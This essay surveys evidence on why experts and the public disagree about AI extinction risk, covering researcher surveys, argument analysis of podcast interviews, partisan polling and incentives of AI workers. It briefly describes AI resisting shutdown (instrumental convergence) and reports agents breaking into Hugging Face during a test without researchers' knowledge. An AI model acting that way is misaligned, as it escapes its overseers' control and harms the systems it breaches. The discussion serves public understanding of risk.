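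The changes in the forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT appeared and spread, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years closer, and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years closer. Both moved closer again in 2024. Researchers answered the same questions each time, so the wording can't explain the trend.

### Asking about extinction

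The wording made less difference to the answers about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked two such questions, drawn from four versions. One version asked people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The others asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

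| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The median probability given to the worst of the five long-run outcomes was also 5%. AI Impacts concludes that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, however the question is asked.

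The last row of the table is still too high, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Swoboda and colleagues describe another, in which people deliberately use AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens. The general question covers both, so it should have received the higher answers. As with the forecasters in Istanbul, naming a cause perhaps reminded some researchers of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

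The medians make this effect look larger than it was. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about a fifth. The same thing happened between 2023 and 2024. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, to 18.3%. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%.

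Portfolio also describes a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern about AI in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the 10% median, since a homeowner can think there is a 1% chance of a fire each year and still name a leaking roof as her main worry. But it means that how worried AI researchers seem about extinction can depend on whether a survey asks how likely it is or what concerns them most.

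In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. AI Impacts remarks that confident optimists and confident pessimists are both rare. The people who argue about AI in public are unusually sure of themselves, so their disagreements are a poor guide to how researchers in general are divided.

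### Who answers

Most researchers invited to take the surveys don't reply. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, compared with about 15% in 2023. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 sets of answers. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey, which would make the published estimates of risk too high.

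Other kinds of selection could affect the answers. People who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to work on it, so they may give earlier dates. The newest survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to survey. Nobody knows how much these effects matter or whether they cancel out.

But low response rates can't explain the gap between the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the two wordings, so anything unusual about respondents was about equally common in both groups. The surveys are therefore better evidence that wording changes researchers' answers than of what all AI researchers believe.

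### What experts have read

Part of the disagreement might come from ignorance of the arguments. The clearest evidence is Field's 2025 survey, which asked 111 AI experts about their familiarity with particular concepts, their objections to AI safety work and their reactions to arguments for it. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An AI system meant to cure cancer and one meant to make money would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that.

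The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such concepts. If they worried less because they didn't know the concepts, explaining the arguments should make them more worried. But worry could also lead people to learn the concepts, since those who are already frightened of AI have more reason to read about it. Or someone might read one weak article, find it unconvincing and never read another, and so end up unworried and unfamiliar with the terms. Field's survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test the first by teaching the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group and then asking everyone the same questions.

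The sample was also small. Even if Field had picked the 111 experts at random, the 21% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and people who agree to answer a survey about AI safety are not a random sample of experts. Some respondents may have known the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name.

An older survey shows how much the choice of term matters. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that machine-learning researchers described themselves as moderately familiar with AI safety, and that 68% wanted the field to give it more priority. But the survey defined AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Almost any engineer has worked on something like that, so a researcher could truthfully report being familiar with AI safety without knowing why anyone thinks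 an AI system would resist being switched off.

In Field's survey, 78% of experts, who came from different backgrounds, agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts' other opinions fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Reading more could move people from one cluster to the other, but differences in reading can't explain the whole division, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration could summarise the arguments for worry well and still put the risk at about 0.1%.

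### Five kinds of premise

Researchers can find out where informed people disagree by breaking their arguments into premises and conclusions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) does this with interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, in which guests often talk for two or three hours, many of them about AI. The interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026, yielded 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Each conclusion rested on a chain of premises, usually four to seven. Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises into five types.

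| Type | What it claims | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was so | New technologies have always led to countermeasures |
| Forecast | Something will happen | AI systems will go on improving and will eventually modify themselves |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages, as a spam filter blocks junk |
| Definitional | Something counts as something else | Controlling superintelligence for ever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" |
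| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI |

About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Koçak and colleagues filled in these missing premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left about 40% of their definitions and values unstated, presumably because these seemed obvious.

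Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic, even if the people who held them had never met. For each pair, they asked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the premises that conflicted. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was settled. For example, two people who argue about whether to take an umbrella may disagree only about whether it will rain.

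### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent AI researchers, told Fridman that talk of AI catastrophe is overblown. He expects that an AI system trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would filter out the attack. Countermeasures have followed earlier breakthroughs, and he thinks new AI methods spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. If all this is right, people can manage the dangers as they arise.

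Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued that nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence forever. Such a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, which no complex program has done. Mathematical proofs can make it nearly certain that a program is safe, but never completely certain, especially if the program rewrites itself or stores parts of its code elsewhere. Companies recover from ordinary computer security failures, but a failure to control superintelligence could cause human extinction, which would be irreversible.

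LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be terrible, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three underlying disagreements. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one. The third, which they class as factual, is whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about dangers that people can't recover from. The other four disagreements they found would all disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about how gradually AI will improve.

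The labels are less certain than they look. Deciding whether past countermeasures are a guide to an unrecoverable disaster again requires choosing a reference class, and no list of past facts will settle that choice. Some of the dispute may also be about definitions or values, namely how safe is safe enough. Most people consider flying safe even though nobody can guarantee that airliners will never crash. LeCun could likewise accept that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still call the danger manageable. Yampolskiy holds that when the loss would be total, anything short of a guarantee is a failure.

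### Forecasts and causes more than values

Across all the pairs that disagreed about existential risk, forecasts and causal claims made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements. A type of premise could cause many disagreements just because people mention it often, so Koçak and colleagues also compared each type's share of the disagreements with its share of all the speakers' claims.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
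|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

These speakers therefore talk about facts more than anything else, but they argue about them much less than this would suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration reached a similar diagnosis, and the answers to one question in the first AI Impacts survey had suggested the same much earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked researchers how likely it was that the intelligence explosion argument, the causal claim that AI able to improve AI would set off very rapid progress, is broadly correct. It offered five ranges from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely", and each received between 12% and 26% of the answers.

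Values and definitions seem to matter more in disputes about AI companions than in disputes about extinction. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that talking to an AI system can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but thought that comfort from an artificial friend is no substitute for real friendship. Values made up about 33% of the disagreements on this topic, compared with 26% of the premises, and definitions were also somewhat more common than expected. Neither difference was statistically significant, because the podcast contained few conclusions about companionship. Causal claims were still the most common root of disagreement, so the evidence doesn't show that values and definitions dominate this debate.

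Optimists and pessimists also contradict each other less often about AI companionship than about existential risk. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, the two could not both be true in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, compared with 26% of those about companionship.

### How far to trust the podcast

All the speakers were guests on one show, whose host likes to discuss science and technology. A podcast about ethics or religion might well have brought out more disagreement about values. The interviews also span eight years, which makes some comparisons harder to interpret. Koçak and colleagues compare the investor Ray Dalio with OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of jobs, but Dalio gave his interview in 2019, more than three years before Altman's. Forecasts made before and after ChatGPT's release may differ only because the later speaker had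 seen more of what AI could do.

Language models did most of the sorting. Two models separately analysed summaries of each interview, and a third compared their analyses and made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from thirty summaries. In November 2025 they had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After improvements to the system, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservations, but these came from the same thirty summaries, so the system may do less well on others. The students were also judging whether the arguments had been extracted correctly, which is easier than judging whether a disagreement is causal or evaluative. When the models supply a value that a speaker never mentioned, nobody can check it against the transcript.

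The most serious limit is that people's stated reasons may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this and say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. For example, an engineer who dreads giving up his career might sincerely argue that AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. The models would correctly record a forecast, but the data would not include his motive.

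## Polls, party loyalty and public attention

Pollsters can ask people which party they support and track whether opinions about AI change as party leaders take sides. But polls, like the podcast interviews, can't reveal anyone's motives.

### How a technical question becomes partisan

Few people have time to judge for themselves whether a pesticide is safe or a trade agreement is wise, so many ask what politicians they trust think. Political scientists call such signals elite cues. Politicisation, the process by which opinions on a question come to follow party or group loyalty, often starts when leaders who had ignored a question take opposite sides on it in public. Their supporters may then start to treat holding the right opinion as a sign of belonging to the group. A woman whose friends all think that worrying about AI is hysterical will face their disapproval if she disagrees, whereas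 being wrong about AI will do her almost no harm, because her opinion won't affect what happens. If she also gets her information mainly from her own side, as Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students did when they could choose, she will rarely hear the best case against her view.

Following a party's cue can be sensible, since a politician who shares a voter's values may also have better advisers. It becomes a mistake when the party label outweighs better evidence the voter already has. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested when this happens by giving Americans strong or weak arguments about policies such as oil drilling and telling them where the parties stood. People who read that the parties were close together tended to side with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties were far apart tended to follow their own party even when its argument was weaker, and they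 felt more confident in the opinions they formed.

Some of this may be preventable. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) found that warning people in advance that someone might politicise a scientific question made them give more weight to what scientists agreed on. Correcting the politicised claims afterwards also helped, but less.

### Opinions on unfamiliar technologies

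In the 2000s, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of billionths of a metre) was new and abstract, and it was not associated with either major American party. Most people had barely heard of it. The few who knew about it mostly liked it, so some observers expected everyone else to like it once they learned more.

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 1,850 Americans. Some participants read a balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks, and others read nothing about it. The researchers also measured participants' general outlooks, which ranged from favouring individual responsibility and respect for authority to favouring equality and looking after one another. Among those who had read nothing, about 61% at each extreme thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among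 those who had read the balanced account, the figures were about 86% at the individual-responsibility extreme and 23% at the equality extreme.

The same information moved the two groups in opposite directions. The researchers concluded that people who liked new technology were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it, and that learning about it had not made people like it.

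This doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Whether benefits outweigh risks is partly a question of values, and two people can believe the same account but disagree about how much a cleaner factory or a sick worker matters. People who had read nothing were probably close to guessing. But the experiment does show that giving people more facts about a new technology can divide them, even without the involvement of political parties. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a related experiment that varied which advocates made the arguments. People gave more credit to advocates who seemed to share their values.

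James Druckman and Toby Bolsen tested how much facts influence people who also hear persuasive framing. Their experiments, published in 2011, concerned genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in solar cells. One frame presented the nanotubes as a question of energy supply and another as a question of health. Some versions added a research finding, such as a harmful reaction in mice. The working paper, *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies*, reports that facts had no more influence than people's values did, and that adding a fact to a frame made it little more persuasive. Once people had formed an opinion, they also tended to interpret new facts in its favour. As with Taber and Lodge's students, some of this may have been reasonable trust in their existing beliefs.

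Neither technology had stakes like AI's, but the experiments reduce the need for a special explanation of why people divide over AI. They would fit the general-limits explanation best if people turned out to be no more divided over AI than over those two technologies.

### Politicians take sides

An early fight over AI in the United States concerned federal pre-emption, the use of national power to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, after several prominent Republicans joined Democrats in opposing it. In December President Trump ordered the government to challenge state AI laws in court.

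Investors and executives from the AI industry put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates of both parties who oppose strict AI regulation. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours more regulation.

Trump has since opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In late September 2026, he and six leading companies agreed on voluntary safety principles, which include working with independent auditors. The accord states no consequences for companies that don't comply, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

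These events gave voters mixed cues. Reuters names both the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a hard-right ally of Trump, among those calling for federal action on AI. A Republican looking to her own side for guidance will get one answer from the president and another from Bannon. Few published experiments randomly attach party labels to AI policies, so most evidence about how such cues affect opinion comes from polls.

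### How the parties changed places

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

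| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats by 7 points |

The gap between the parties on this question was twice as large in 2021 as it is now, so the answers don't show AI becoming more partisan, but the gap has changed direction. The parties drew level in the first survey after Trump returned to office, as we would expect if people were more comfortable with a technology when their own side was in charge of it.

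The change came mostly from people with strong political views. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. This also fits the idea of elite cues, because people with strong views tend to follow politics more closely and to know what their leaders say.

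But Democrats may also have been concerned about jobs. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share among Republicans went from 70% to 68%. That expectation could have raised Democrats' concern independently of party loyalty, or party loyalty could have led them to expect job losses. Pew's figures can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody randomly assigned people to receive party cues.

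Opinions about extinction changed differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Almost all of the new gap therefore came from liberals becoming more worried.

YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up to take surveys. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) gives this as a reason to leave such polls out. Roser cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while a Pew survey with a randomly recruited sample found 3%. YouGov's percentages could be wrong for similar reasons. The change between its two polls is somewhat more reliable, since a flaw that affects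 both equally would largely cancel out.

### Divisions within the parties

By late 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans on most questions about AI, but the gap varied a lot. The table combines answers from Reuters and The Pulse of NH with answers from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the AP-NORC poll.

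| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 66% | 36% | The Pulse of NH |
| Limit the building of data centres | 69% | 43% | Reuters |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | Reuters |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that people can't decide things without AI | 68% | 55% | The Pulse of NH |

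The largest gap between the parties is on inequality, which they were arguing about long before AI became a political issue. Some of the division over AI may therefore reflect older disagreements. A Republican who thinks politicians make too much of inequality in general will probably also think so when the question mentions AI.

One measure of how closely opinion follows party is how much knowing people's party helps in guessing their opinions. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, guessing "more concerned" for everyone on Pew's 2026 question would be right 52.5% of the time. Guessing it only for the Democrats would be right 53.5% of the time. On inequality, knowing people's party raises accuracy from 51% to 65%. On regulation it doesn't help, because most people in both parties want more.

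Republicans and Democrats differ on AI, but on many questions the larger disagreement is within each party. A third of Republicans told Reuters that the Trump administration hadn't taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. In Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies. Voters also don't seem to have decided which party would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

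Some surveys have found an even weaker link between party and views of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views of AI in a mid-September poll "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and the demographic model explained only 8% of the variation between people. In Britain, however, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to be more favourable towards a range of uses of AI, so the link with political outlook isn't purely a response to Trump.

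Party loyalty also can't explain the best-known disagreements on this subject. Carlsmith and Soares published their estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute held its first tournament, when the two parties had barely begun to argue about AI. If politics is distorting experts' judgement now, it is adding to a disagreement that was already enormous.

### Whether people run out of worry

People who aren't influenced by party loyalty may still pay very little attention to AI. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber described a "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. For example, farmers in Argentina had seemed to worry less about the climate as their political worries grew.

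The pandemic provided a better test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that they had become less worried about climate change. In a later study, Matthew Sisco and colleagues separated worry from attention. They found that attention to the pandemic seemed to displace attention to climate change, but that people who became more worried about one tended to become more worried about the other. It seems that people can stay worried about a danger while reading and talking about it less. A poll that asks only how worried they are would then miss the drop in attention.

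People may also deliberately avoid learning something relevant, even when it would be easy to find out. This is called information avoidance. For example, the child of someone with Huntington's disease, which destroys the brain and can't be cured, has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A test can tell them whether they have, but most people at risk never take it. Gowers did something similar, on a smaller scale, when he left *Animal Liberation* unread.

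Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction from AI have failed to mobilise people for long. They suggest that public interest has been limited because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in the message about their own lives. They find that concern rises more when messages describe nearer harms, such as losing a job or damage to relationships and mental health.

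Several of these researchers work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, and they measured how well messages work. A misleading message can still work well. People might also hear about extinction and do nothing for reasons other than avoidance. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* when he talked about AI. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Of AI in general he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He hadn't avoided the subject, but he couldn't see what to do about it.

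### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

If people's capacity for worry or attention is limited, talk of extinction from AI might make them care less about discrimination, false information and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of present harm or as beneficial, and then said how concerned they were about different risks.

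The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more whichever headlines they had read. Hoes drew a limited conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. She doesn't seem to have been hoping to support people who worry about extinction. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes her for announcing the paper by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", and argues that any bias of hers would have worked against this finding.

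The experiments are good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI, but weaker evidence about attention. Participants could rate every risk as very worrying without having to choose between them, and they answered soon after reading a few headlines. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when newspapers run extinction stories for a year and have less room for anything else.

Critics of talk about extinction are mostly concerned with governments, where attention is scarcer than in a questionnaire. Ministers have a fixed number of advisers, and a legislative committee that holds only one AI hearing in the spring can't use it to examine software that screens job applicants if the hearing is about superintelligence. In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reposted a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they thought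 p(doom) was now influencing policy to an unprecedented degree. They write that a 10% risk of extinction within a few decades would obviously be a top priority if the estimate were sound, and object that policymakers may assume it is. They also argue that a focus on extinction and superintelligence gets in the way of a broader idea of safety.

This may be right, but Hoes and Gilardi's results neither support nor refute it. Concerns also don't always compete for governments' attention. A law that made companies report serious failures of their systems would help with both discrimination and loss of control, and a scare about either might get it passed. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that existential risk had displaced other concerns, but that was before 2026. Researchers could now compare how many hearings, bills and staff dealt with present harms before and after the surge of interest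 in extinction.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI paused some of its training. According to Insider.gr's Greek retelling of a Bloomberg article, people who predict disaster from AI had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but now their fears had entered public consciousness.

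Some observers had expected an event like this to change opinions quickly. Before the incidents, in a discussion at The Argument, a political magazine, the political analyst Lakshya Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. If people had dismissed AI risk mainly because it was abstract, seeing agents escape human control should have made them more worried. People who were already worried had less room to change, so the gap between the two groups should have narrowed.

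The best available comparison shows no such change. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The margin of error was two points, which could hide a small increase but not a large one. On a more specific question, the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose military targets did rise over the same period, from 49% to 57%, though the incidents may not have been the reason.

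How worried people seem about AI depends heavily on what a poll asks. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but a person can be somewhat concerned about a risk of one in a thousand. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH describes, only 33% called the risk of extinction high.

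In that poll, taken after the incidents, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, the danger that had just been in the news. This included majorities of every party and age group. Democrats were still much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. The pollsters give no earlier figures for either question, so the agreement on hacking may predate the incidents.

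YouGov's figures also suggest that views are not converging, since liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart on extinction in September. Part of that gap probably opened before the summer. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned that some technology would end humanity, though the question did not name one.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that abstractness was the main obstacle. The incidents damaged computers and killed nobody, so they made loss of control concrete but left extinction about as hard to picture as before. They also came during the campaign for the November elections, as politicians were taking sides, so the campaign could have cancelled out any unifying effect the incidents had. And someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 3% would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question,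 as would someone who had already expected something like this and so had no reason to change her mind.

Expert forecasts provide a baseline but no proper comparison. In late spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the institute, gives their answer as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In September the institute began collecting forecasts from AI models, which Harford reports as below 0.5% and below 5% for similar events, but that project has no earlier figures either.

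The views of several well-known people don't seem to have converged after the incidents. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, told readers in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Narayanan and Kapoor, who had seen the same news, wrote that estimates of existential risk were no more rigorous than in 2024. But journalists tend to quote people with firm opinions, who may be the least likely to change them.

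In early October, the technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Nobody had asked these researchers the same questions in the spring, so the survey can't show who had changed their mind.

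The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could show whether abstractness had been holding down the lowest estimates. If it had, the panelists who gave those estimates in the spring should raise them by the largest factor when they next answer the same question.

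## Accounts from people who work on AI

People who work at AI companies can use models that nobody outside has seen, and they hear what their colleagues say in private, so their opinions are worth having. But many of them would gain or lose a lot of money if the public adopted those opinions, and the people who argue with them have interests too.

### What each group stands to gain

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and says its competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. Employees often also receive equity, which becomes more valuable if investors expect AI to succeed. Many engineers also love the work, and some hope it will save lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few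 years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to hope that AI is safe to build, even if they own no equity.

A researcher who warns about AI may have a salary, friends and a sense of purpose that depend on the belief that it is dangerous. A sceptical professor who has publicly called AI risk science fiction for ten years can't easily change his mind without looking foolish. Each group also has some reason to lean the other way.

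| Group | Reasons to want the risk to be small | Reasons to want the risk to be large |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Salary, equity, enjoying the work with a clear conscience | Feeling important, impressing investors, rules that burden smaller rivals |
| People who warn | Being able to look forward to AI's benefits | Meaning, belonging, funding, being proved right |
| Sceptics | Consistency, a reputation for good sense | Attention for a dramatic change of mind |

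Experiments suggest that motives usually have modest effects on reasoning, but no experimenter has put a participant's whole career at stake.

### Two accounts of bias

A mathematician who once considered working on AI safety later concluded that her belief in the danger had come mostly from biased thinking. She had noticed, for example, that calling a car "self-driving" made her imagine a sensible driver, whereas calling it "pre-driven" made her think of rules that engineers had written in advance. When she restated the arguments for AI risk in the second kind of language, none of them still convinced her. She had also wanted the danger to be real, because her career in mathematics had given her respect and enjoyable, well-paid work, and lacked only a chance to matter to the whole universe.

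Her account is good evidence that a wish for meaning can make these arguments attractive. It gave her a reason to distrust her old estimate, but not to think the true figure was tiny. She then suggested, in what she called a very rough argument, that the chance of AI safety work being effective was below 10^-50. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that, as Ord and colleagues pointed out about particle colliders. Her preferred language can also mislead. Someone who thought of AI agents as "pre-driven" would not have expected them to break into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do.

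In 2018 an AI safety researcher listed biases that might make developers underrate danger. People tend to overestimate how much control they have, to like things more as they become familiar, and to think that misfortunes such as cancer and divorce are more likely to happen to others. They tend to persist with a failing plan because they have put so much into it, and software teams seem especially prone to this. He left the list out of the report he was writing because a prospective co-author thought that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology. He recalls that academics were then very reluctant to acknowledge existential risk from AI at all, because they feared looking weird.

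The list of biases is a reasonable guess about developers, but almost none of the research behind it studied people who build AI. Some of the biases could also affect people who warn about AI's risks. A safety researcher who has spent ten years on a theory of how AI will go wrong has as much reason to persist with it as an engineer has to persist with a product.

### Who ends up studying the question

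A group's opinions can be lopsided even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose 1,000 students read the case for worrying about AI and 100 find it convincing. Forty of those 100 take jobs in AI safety, along with nine of the 900 who were unconvinced. About 82% of the new specialists were convinced before they started, although 90% of the students were not. This doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since people who study volcanoes also tend to think volcanoes are dangerous. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had entered the field undecided.

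AI companies can select in the other direction, because people who are frightened of AI may refuse to build it. Suppose that in a company of 100 people, ten put the risk at 55% and the other ninety put it at 5%, so the average is 10%. If the ten resign, the average falls to 5% without anyone changing their mind.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere is uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk because a similar selection affects which arguments people discover and pass on. If twenty people spend their careers looking for reasons to worry and two look for reasons not to, there will be more published reasons to worry whether or not AI is dangerous. Readers can therefore learn about the risk by checking whether the arguments are sound, but not by counting them.

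### When a motive counts against a claim

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true. The number by which a Bayesian listener multiplies her odds is called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = Pr(she says it, if it is true) / Pr(she says it, if it is false)

Suppose a listener is 70% sure that a company's new model is safe, and then the chief executive announces that it is. If he would say so about 95% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still be 70% sure. If he would say so about 95% of safe models but only 50% of dangerous ones, the ratio is 1.9 and she should become about 82% sure.

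In the first case, the executive's motive makes his statement uninformative, but the statement still isn't evidence of danger. People often make the mistake of treating a claim as probably false because the person making it has an interest in it. His silence could be informative, though. Suppose he would call 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous models safe. He would then stay silent about 5% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, so his silence should quadruple the listener's odds that the model is dangerous, raising her probability from 30% to about 63%.

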